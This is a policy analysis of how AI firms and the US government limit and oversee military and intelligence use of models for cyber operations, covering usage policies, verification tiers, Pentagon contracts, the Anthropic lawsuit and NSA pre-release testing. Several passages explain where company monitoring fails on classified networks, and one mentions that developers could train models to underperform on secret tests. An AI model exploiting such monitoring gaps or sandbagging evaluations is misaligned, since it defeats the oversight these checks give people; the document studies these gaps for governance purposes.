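If the router's maker does business in China, a warning from the NSA could oblige it under the Chinese rules to report the flaw to the Chinese ministry within two days, while all 55,000 routers were still unpatched. The NSA could reduce this danger by helping the maker prepare a patch quickly, or by first giving US bases and allies a way to protect themselves. Keeping the flaw secret would avoid the report, but it would not stop Chinese researchers from finding the flaw with their own model.

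## Limits set by the companies

If an NSA analyst uses an AI model to find a router flaw, the government decides whether to disclose it. The company that supplied the model can only influence the work before that decision, by limiting what the model may help with. AI companies set these limits through usage policies, access tiers and contracts.

Suppose the analyst asks a model to build a working exploit for the router. The usage policy determines whether the customer may ask for this. To enforce the policy, the company monitors for misuse and can warn a customer, limit its access or close its account. The access tier affects whether the model will answer, and software enforces it immediately by blocking or allowing the request. A contract can replace parts of the policy with rules written for one customer. If the customer breaks those rules, the company can end the contract or sue, though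 suing a defence ministry over secret work would be difficult.

### How Anthropic came to allow offensive operations

In 2024 Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy in contracts with selected government agencies. These let the agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for example to identify sabotage campaigns or warn of military action. The bans on designing weapons, spreading disinformation and "malicious cyber operations" still applied.

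Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company considers when it chooses agencies, including their legal powers, their willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, their safeguards against misuse, and how much independent and democratic oversight they have. In December 2025 this page still listed the ban on malicious cyber operations. Anthropic had also added a section on breaking into computers and networks to its rules for ordinary customers that year (Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025)).

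In October 2025, Axios cited one anonymous source who said Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, its set of models for national security users, as long as a human was in the loop. The source said agencies had until then used Claude only for tasks such as analysing cyber threats. Anthropic did not respond to Axios.

Anthropic's later lawsuit against the department confirmed much of this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that by January 2026 the usage policy for the department's platform partners permitted offensive cyber operations. These partners are the companies, such as Palantir, whose systems the department used to access Claude. The court did not mention in that finding whether a human had to be in the loop.

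The public page and the department's terms may not have contradicted each other, since Anthropic may not consider a lawful military operation "malicious". The page also covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, and Anthropic had already placed its strongest models at a higher level on its risk scale. But someone who read the page in December would have had little reason to expect that Claude could soon help the Pentagon attack foreign networks.

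On 26 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) itself listed "cyber operations" among the department's uses of Claude, without specifying whether they were defensive or offensive.

### The current policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, forbids customers to look for or exploit vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation. It also bans creating malware and carrying out denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that nobody can use it. Customers may test systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes in that version as clarifications.

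The policy therefore relies mainly on consent to separate acceptable security work from attacks. This makes it stricter than American military doctrine, which can classify wiping an intruder's foreign server as defensive even without the owner's consent. The policy also forbids disrupting power grids and interfering with military bases, which are common targets in war.

Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. For such an agency, legal authority can replace the system owner's consent. The public policy doesn't name the agencies that have these contracts, so readers can't reliably tell from it what the NSA or Cyber Command may do with Claude.

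Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*, reported that from 8 December 2026 no user, including vetted security customers, may use Claude to develop new or improved methods of breaking widely used cryptography, regardless of consent. Vetted customers may still look for bugs in encryption software, because a bug affects one program rather than the mathematics that many programs rely on. Anthropic expected its new checks to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus model, but warned that they might also block legitimate work in number theory.

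The rule came after Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies promised to stop their models from helping to build attacks on that encryption. Breaking foreign codes is one of the NSA's oldest tasks, so the rule could matter a great deal to the agency. But Anthropic can adapt its terms for governments, and it isn't clear whether the rule would apply to an agency with its own contract.

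### Access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

The model can refuse to help even a customer who complies with the usage policy. Anthropic's main remedy is its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including open source maintainers | Investigating intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | None by default |
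| Red Team Access | Organisations whose teams attack systems with permission | Penetration testing, building exploits and offensive tools | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids or flight systems | Authorised attacks on those systems, research into the most dangerous techniques | 25 |

All three tiers prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also refuses any request with a stated malicious purpose. The tiers loosen only the cyber safeguards, so the usage policy and the safeguards in fields such as biology still apply.

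The army team that breaks into the army's own depot server to test its defences would probably need Red Team Access. If the team's agent found a connection to the haulage contractor's computers, the tier would not permit the agent to follow it without the contractor's agreement. The tier also would not cover entering the intruder's rented server abroad, whatever the army's reasons.

Government teams go through much the same vetting as companies' in-house attack teams, except that they don't have to prove that their organisation has a serious security programme. A company team can prove this with a recognised certificate, for example. Both kinds of team must name the team and its leader, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. They must also show some evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted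 test report.

Approval of each test is the hardest part to check. Anthropic can verify that an applicant works for a defence ministry, but would have to take the ministry's word about who authorised a secret test. By default, the programme also requires Anthropic to keep customers' data to look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, but the default would be unacceptable for most classified work.

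For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government". An allied army that wanted to use Claude to test its own country's power grid might therefore depend on the US government's view of the request. This is a sensible precaution for the United States, but the ally might not want US officials to know which parts of its grid it was worried about.

OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, making or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. By August, its Daybreak programme offered access through Daybreak Blue, which removes only the company's filters, and Daybreak Red, which provides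 the far more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The companies loosen their safeguards in different ways. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on its standard models according to the customer's tier, while OpenAI reserves a separately trained model, which refuses fewer requests, for its most trusted users. If that model leaked, anyone who obtained it would also face fewer refusals. Both programmes require authorisation for the work. It is less clear whether OpenAI vets a government team, such as the staff at NATO's communications agency, in the same way as it vets a team at a bank.

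Vetting also helps only if the agency uses a version of the model whose safeguards have been adjusted for its work. According to the district court, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

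The access tiers are designed for customers who have permission to enter the systems they test. The contract matters more for military work in other people's networks. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. This provision lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the company's ordinary policy would forbid it.

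OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War for classified networks on 27 February and published parts of it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company added more language on 2 March. In May, the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, and it isn't clear whether that changed any of the earlier terms.

The main clause lets the department use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. American law authorises the military to carry out secret operations in cyberspace, so a properly approved attack on a foreign network would ordinarily be lawful. On its own, this clause would let the army in the depot example wipe the intruder's server if it had the necessary orders.

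OpenAI says that nobody may use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. These limits do not mention offensive cyber operations. For example, an operation that disables a foreign air defence network involves no surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon directive that the contract cites on autonomous weapons does not cover cyberspace capabilities.

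The published clauses are narrower than the red lines. They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and from taking over high-stakes decisions only where a rule already requires a human's approval.

OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The contract gives a date for the weapons directive, which supports this reading. But the broader phrase about law, regulation and department policy has no date, and the department's lawyers could read it as including future changes.

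The surveillance clauses are more detailed. They require the department to follow several intelligence laws and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. The March addition bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with data bought from commercial brokers. These clauses could affect cyber work if a search for foreign intruders collected Americans' messages, but they don't restrict what the department does to a foreign computer.

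**Cloud-only deployment.** OpenAI runs its models in data centres and doesn't install them on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field such as drones. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so the cloud requirement rules them out. The requirement restricts cyber operations much less, because an operator can work at a desk connected to the classified cloud and pass the model's commands to other tools.

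OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its filters and other safeguards, and says it will not give the department models with the guardrails off or without safety training. Of the published terms, this one could most directly limit offensive work. OpenAI could configure its filters to block requests for exploits even if the contract allowed the operation, but it hasn't publicly promised to do so.

OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government, and safety researchers with clearances will be "in the loop". It is unclear from the published terms whether these staff will see individual requests or be able to stop them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told employees that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, would have final authority over how the Pentagon used the technology.

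In March OpenAI added that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. Serving them would require a new agreement. The exclusion appears in OpenAI's explanation but not in the two new contract clauses it quoted.

The exclusion also does not seem to cover US Cyber Command, an important customer, because it is a military command rather than an intelligence agency. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, asked whether intelligence staff on a joint task force could use the system, and whether they could ask colleagues elsewhere in the department to run tasks for them. The exclusion would achieve little if an NSA analyst could send the router question to a Cyber Command officer.

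OpenAI said its agreement had stronger protections than Anthropic's earlier one. The claim is reasonable on enforcement, because OpenAI can block requests with its filters, while Anthropic relied on contractual promises in its work for the department. But Anthropic wanted its two restrictions to apply even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI's published clauses mostly follow existing law, which may be why the department accepted them.

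Google's reported terms seem to give the company less control. In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly stated that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations, and required it to help adjust its safety filters if the government asked. OpenAI says it keeps control of its own filters. Google's reported exceptions did not include offensive cyber operations either.

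### The Anthropic dispute

The best-known conflict over such terms had little to do with cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the district court, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic said it supported every other lawful national security use. That would include lawful attacks on foreign networks.

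On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

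Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had based it on two laws. The district court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The government had originally argued that Anthropic might have secret access to its models after deployment, but by the time of the ruling it accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

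On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a broader procurement law from 2018. The majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On that reading, even a well-meaning supplier could be a risk if it could change a product so that it no longer did something the department needed.

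The courts also differed on the department's motive. The California court thought the department had acted because Anthropic criticised the government, while the D.C. Circuit thought it had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. The distinction matters for other suppliers because American law protects a company's right to criticise the government but gives it no right to a defence contract on its own terms.

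Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would also have to choose between accepting the department's demands and being labelled a threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, the department can keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law.

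The dispute weakened but did not remove the companies' ability to impose limits. A supplier now knows that it could lose all its business with the department if it refuses a term. But a company with an unusually capable model can still bargain, even with a customer that has formally labelled it a risk. The California court noted in August that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

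### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Voters can replace a president, but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold or change an important technology creates a risk for an operation even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

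After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that this made officials doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Whatever happened, a commander whose team is halfway into an enemy network has good reason to want a model that its maker can't shut off.

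This argument holds only if the law is an adequate limit. For secret operations, the government's lawyers often decide what is lawful, and a court might never examine their reasoning. Laperruque points out that officials have never publicly explained why buying Americans' data in bulk complies with the Fourth Amendment. Operations in foreign networks are at least as secret. In practice, "any lawful use" may therefore mean any use the government's lawyers have approved.

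The companies argue that they know things about their models that officials don't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company's proposed limits came from its understanding of how the models behave and where they fail. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, but thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly for a different reason, arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

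The claim about reliability is the stronger reason for a company to set limits, because testing can support or refute it. It also applies to cyber operations, where an agent that mistakes a hospital's server for a military one could do great harm. The agent's maker may know how often it makes such mistakes. Yet neither Anthropic nor OpenAI set a red line on cyber attacks over this concern. The claim about outdated law is harder for a company to act on, because correcting the law is normally a legislature's job, though a company's limit may be the only one if Congress does nothing.

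Much of the disagreement concerns a company's power to refuse certain uses before signing a contract and its power to interfere with an operation that has already begun. If a company refuses, the department can choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Interference is more dangerous, but a contract could address it by setting the forbidden uses in advance and requiring several months' notice before the company withdraws its model. These terms would not satisfy officials who reject any restriction on lawful use, but they would remove the risk of a model stopping during an operation.

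The department does expect companies to use their own judgement about other customers. In June, Michael expressed concern about "cyber weapons" such as Mythos and said companies had a responsibility to be careful with models that people could turn into weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). This is consistent with "any lawful use" if the government regards itself as a uniquely trustworthy customer. A foreign government buying the same model could reason the same way about itself.

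Critics of the contracts object that outsiders can't check either side's promises. OpenAI has published selected clauses but not the whole agreement. When a member of the public pressed for more, Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, replied that she was not "obligated to share contract language with you". She also said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place, so the agency's exclusion may be temporary rather than a matter of principle.

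The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* quotes Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, who did not believe the contract contained the NSA exclusion. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so both have reasons to be critical of OpenAI. But Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, made the same basic point, that only releasing the contract could settle the matter.

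Some of the contract text can reasonably stay secret, because a task order could reveal a target and details of the filters could help an attacker get around them. A list of forbidden uses usually reveals neither, and OpenAI has published some clauses, which shows that at least part of such a contract can be public. The main question for cyber work is whether the department may use the model to enter networks without their owners' permission, and one more published sentence would answer it.

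### What a company can see on a classified network

Even a clear restriction is hard to enforce if the company can't tell when a customer breaks it. The court record and OpenAI's announcement describe quite different arrangements for classified or sensitive work.

| Service | Monitoring and filters | What the company can see | Can the company block a request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Claude | Run in real time | Stored requests, unless the customer has an exemption | Yes |
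| Claude Gov at the Defense Department | A monitor gives each request a risk score | Not the scores, and it has no direct view of use | No, though the model's training may make it refuse |
| OpenAI's classified cloud service | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates | Not public in detail; cleared staff have some role | Apparently, through its filters |

At the Defense Department, Claude Gov's monitor could record a score showing that a request looked dangerous, but Anthropic could not read the score or intervene. The district court described the usage policy there as a purely contractual limit that the company had no technical means of enforcing. If a unit had used Claude for one of the two purposes that Anthropic prohibited, the company might have learned of it only from a partner, an official or the press. Anthropic said in February that, to the best of its knowledge, these two prohibitions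 had not affected a single government mission, but it could see little of what the missions involved.

OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the department respects the red lines. Its filters could plausibly detect some breaches, such as a request to track thousands of named Americans. They would be much worse at detecting breaches in cyber operations, because a filter that flagged a request for a router exploit would have no access to the order authorising the work or to details of the network the team plans to enter.

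A cleared engineer could ask the analyst what the target is, but the analyst might answer that the work is lawful and that the engineer has no need to know. Even if the analyst explained everything, secrecy rules could prevent the engineer from asking the company's lawyers for advice unless the lawyers also had the right clearance.

A company has more control over its future models than over how its current ones are used. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude. The judges replied that the company still shapes the model's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. An AI company could therefore train its next model to refuse to build exploits for anyone, including the NSA. But training can't enable a model to verify that an analyst's orders are genuine or that the target is the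 right one. Checking that requires access to the orders as well as the requests, and most people with that access work for the government.

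## Oversight by government and legislature

In the United States, senior officials approve operations in foreign networks, and committees of Congress learn about most of these operations afterwards. Newer arrangements let the government test AI models before release. The rules for operations barely mention AI, and little in the public testing rules covers how agencies later use the models.

### What Congress learns about military operations

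Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, requires the defense secretary to conduct operations in cyberspace, including secret ones, "when appropriately authorized". These operations may fall short of hostilities, a term from the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits how long a president can fight without Congress's approval. The military can therefore conduct authorized operations in peacetime to prepare for a possible conflict or deter one.

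The section also counts secret military operations in cyberspace as "traditional military activity". Traditional military activities are exempt from American law's strict rules for covert action, in which the government hides its role in events abroad. According to DefenseScoop's *Are DOD's rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?*, Congress added this wording in 2018 to keep other agencies from objecting that a secret cyber operation was really covert action.

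The secretary must brief the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of the House and the Senate every quarter on the previous quarter's operations, so the committees might not hear about an operation in early January until April or later.

Section 395 requires faster notice of "sensitive" operations. The secretary must notify the same committees in writing no later than 48 hours after the operation. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, an operation is sensitive if it meets three conditions:

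1. The US armed forces carry it out.
2. They intend a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organisation, or against a country with which the United States is not openly in hostilities.
3. The department rates at least one risk as medium or high. The risks include effects on bystanders, the gain or loss of intelligence, political retaliation, and detection when the operation is meant to stay hidden. The secretary can also choose to give notice when every rating is low.

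The rule covers both offensive and defensive operations, so the department can't avoid giving notice by calling the wiping of a foreign server a defensive response. But it doesn't cover operations against a country that the United States is openly fighting. It probably doesn't cover quietly copying files either, because the team doesn't intend to affect the system.

Section 396 requires the Secretary of Defense to send the congressional defense committees a quarterly report with the combined results of the armed services' legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended for use as weapons. If a unit uses an approved capability as a weapon, the secretary must notify the committees within 48 hours, even during open war.

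A general-purpose model is hardly "intended for use as a weapon", but an agent that a military team builds on one to destroy data may well be, in which case lawyers would have to review the agent. The section doesn't specify whether they must also examine the underlying model, or repeat the review when the team replaces that model. Cyber Command wants to switch freely between suppliers' models, so it could change an important part of an approved weapon without a clear duty to tell Congress.

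### Approval under NSPM-13

Congress mostly hears about military operations after they end, so the executive branch provides the check beforehand. American officials feared that offensive cyber operations would lead to escalation, so they used to treat them rather like nuclear weapons, with the president approving their use. In 2018 President Trump replaced the Obama administration's policy with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which delegated authority to the defense secretary.

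The memorandum is classified, but its outline is public. Before an operation, the department consults other agencies, which might already be watching the same server or using it to collect intelligence. Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's top lawyer, said that the official with delegated authority, rather than the National Security Council, runs this process. Other agencies can still object but find it harder to delay a decision indefinitely.

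In April 2025 Lieutenant General William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting commander, told senators that NSPM-13 had increased the command's ability to carry out operations "tenfold". The military had conducted very few before 2018, so a tenfold increase could still mean a modest number of operations.

Some officials in the Biden administration tried to reverse part of the change, DefenseScoop reported. Since 2025, most of the pressure has been to loosen the rules further. Katie Sutton, then the nominee for the Pentagon's senior cyber policy post, told the Senate that the 2018 rules needed another look, partly because of AI. One practical reason, according to a former military official, is that Cyber Command works around the clock, but if it tries to consult civilian agencies on a Saturday night, it may have to choose between waiting and breaking the rules.

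This is as much a reason to have officials on call at weekends as to loosen the rules. Tom Wingfield, a former Pentagon official now at RAND, suggested that AI could also help those supervising operations by giving them better information sooner and building limits into the tools. No later version of NSPM-13 has been made public, nor has any requirement in it that teams tell the approving official which AI model they will use.

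### Intelligence activities and covert action

Intelligence agencies report mainly to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Under Title 50, they must keep these committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant ones they are planning. The law sets no deadline in hours. The same requirement would apply if the NSA used an AI model to copy files from a foreign server to gather intelligence.

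Covert action has stricter rules. The president must approve it in a written "finding" that explains why it is necessary. The intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the action begins, though in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit access to eight congressional leaders. A president who notifies neither group beforehand must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

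A finding must also disclose whether outsiders will take a significant part in the action, but government contractors don't count as outsiders. An AI company working as a contractor could therefore adapt a model for a covert action, or send engineers to help run it, without appearing in the finding.

### One operation by two routes

Suppose the army with the 60 depots is American, and a foreign intelligence service controls the server that received the stolen passwords. The two countries are at peace. The US government wants to wipe the server without revealing its involvement. It has an AI agent, built on a commercial model, that can do this.

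If Cyber Command takes the job, its staff write a plan and rate the risks. They rate the chance of detection and the effect on bystanders as low, but the chance of retaliation as medium, because the other government may guess who was responsible. The CIA does not object. The defence secretary approves the plan, and the agent wipes the server at 2 a.m. on Tuesday. The defence committees must receive written notice by 2 a.m. on Thursday. If the staff had rated every risk as low, and nobody had approved the agent as a weapon, the committees might not have heard about the operation until the next quarterly briefing.

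If the CIA carries out the same operation as a covert action, the president must first sign a finding. The intelligence committees, or at least the eight congressional leaders, would normally be told beforehand. Sections 395 and 396 exempt covert action, so the defence committees need not be notified.

The agent may issue exactly the same commands in both cases.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who hears | How soon | What it reveals about AI |
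|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 394 | Any military cyber operation | Defence committees | At the next quarterly briefing | Nothing specified |
| Section 395 | A sensitive military operation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards | Nothing specified |
| Section 396 | Legal review or use of a cyber weapon | Defence committees | Quarterly for reviews, within 48 hours for use | Possibly an agent, if the department treats it as a weapon |
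| Intelligence reporting | Intelligence activities, including significant planned ones | Intelligence committees | No fixed number of hours | Nothing specified |
| Covert action finding | A hidden attempt to influence events abroad | Intelligence committees or eight leaders | Normally beforehand | Outside participants, but not contractors |

*Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers* (Ravert, 2026) gives three reasons why Congress struggles to oversee cyber operations. The operations happen quickly, most fall below the legal threshold for war, and the defence and intelligence committees don't always share information. AI makes the problem of speed worse. An agent as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra was in the British tests could finish an operation in less than a day, and the defence committees might not hear about it for another two days.

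### Access to models before release

The Trump administration's June 2026 order calling for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), also told several departments and agencies to design classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

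Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not permit mandatory licensing. The White House said in a statement quoted by PBS that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

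The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers refuse to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that government systems holding sensitive details about many models would become a target for attackers.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reports that the programme excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Early access would give the government less control over these than over closed models, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. But agencies would still benefit from knowing what attackers were about to get.

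The administration has not published the framework that companies use to take part. Nolan reported critics' worry that officials might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September, a group of advocates asked President Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that developers will see their own results only "as appropriate" and can do little to challenge a decision that their model is covered.

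The administration has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who may use an unreleased model and for what purpose.

The scheme may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it.

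The NSA disputed this picture two days later, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their work on cryptography, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate if the government asked for a pause in one area of mathematics and the NSA doesn't regard that as slowing AI.

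### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA wants to use the models as well as test them. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on a government network, or testing the security of classified systems. Kosiba did not say which models the agency used or whether it had any unreleased ones.

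A second presidential directive from June told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. Officials have said that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. The NSA may therefore want a model for its own operations while helping to decide how dangerous that model is.

Suppose a developer gives the NSA a model on 1 March and plans to release it to banks and power companies on 31 March. In the first week, testers find that it can break into a common type of firewall. The agency's defenders want the companies to have the model soon, so that they can find and fix such flaws. The agency's offensive operators would gain from a delay, because until the release they can use the model against foreign firewalls while hardly anyone else has it. Any flaw the testers find should go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but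 that process doesn't cover the timing of a model's release.

The testers might also find a way around the model's safeguards. Telling the developer would protect every user, but keeping it secret might help the NSA manipulate a foreign company's copy of the model. The NSA has a conflict of interest because its duties give it reasons to do both, though this isn't evidence that it has misused a test.

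In the encryption case, VandeHei reported that the NSA publicly urged people to upgrade, sooner than even the companies had expected. The NSA breaks foreign codes, so it could benefit if everyone kept using weak encryption, and its warning helped its foreign targets too. This is some evidence against the simplest suspicion, that the agency would keep quiet about weak encryption in order to exploit it.

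The case for using the NSA to test models is that few others could do it. To judge whether a model is dangerous, a tester must know which attacks work against well-defended networks, and much of that knowledge is classified. VandeHei wrote that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to attack-test the strongest models. In May, Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access (Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026)).

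Himes also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. The department already houses a civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June, however, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restraining it. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, then wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but asked that the two bodies work together and that CAISI keep publishing where possible.

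Britain shows that this division of work is feasible. Its AI Security Institute, which is not an intelligence agency, ran the Zero Energy tests and published the results. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design, contributing its knowledge without having the only say on the result.

Another remedy is possible under the American order, which makes the government's early access subject to "use" requirements. The framework could therefore forbid the NSA from using a test copy in an operation. Whether it does is one of the most important open questions about the unpublished text.

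### Outside auditors under the September accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. They promised stronger internal controls, including measures to stop models from breaking into systems in ways nobody intended. They also promised to hire independent auditors and have a board committee review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

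In December, each of the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These audits examine the supplier directly, which none of the congressional notices requires. For example, an auditor could check whether a company's agents stay inside their test networks. But the public terms cover the company's own controls and don't mention how a defence customer uses the model. An auditor would also need a security clearance to examine classified use.

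The government's side of the accord isn't neutral either, because two leaders of the task force that agreed the dates represent major customers of the companies they are asking to be careful. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, chairs the task force. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is one of its vice chairs.

### Contracts, inspectors general and the defence bill

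The government can enforce a contract more directly than an accord, because it can refuse to pay the supplier. The Defense Department has mainly used its contracts to remove limits on use, through the "any lawful use" provision. Spy agencies may be taking a different approach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a planned AI contract for them omitted this phrase and would ensure that the model was not used on Americans' data. The White House reportedly wanted other companies to accept similar terms. These terms would restrict domestic surveillance but not attacks on foreign networks.

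Other rules protect the systems a model runs on. A government committee can issue binding security directives to owners of national security systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers*, and the NSA's director serves as national manager for those systems. Title 10 also requires certain defence contractors to report when someone breaks into their networks. These rules would help if a foreign intelligence service tried to steal the army's agent, but they don't govern where the army deploys it.

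Congress has begun to address military AI more directly in its annual defence authorisation acts. The act for fiscal 2026 required the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys and to set up a team to assess models. In May 2026, a House draft of the next act included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI faster (CGP's *Friday Flash*, 2026). The reporting programme could fill a gap if it covered incidents such as an AI agent entering the wrong network during an operation, but it would add little to oversight of this work if it covered only faults in office software.

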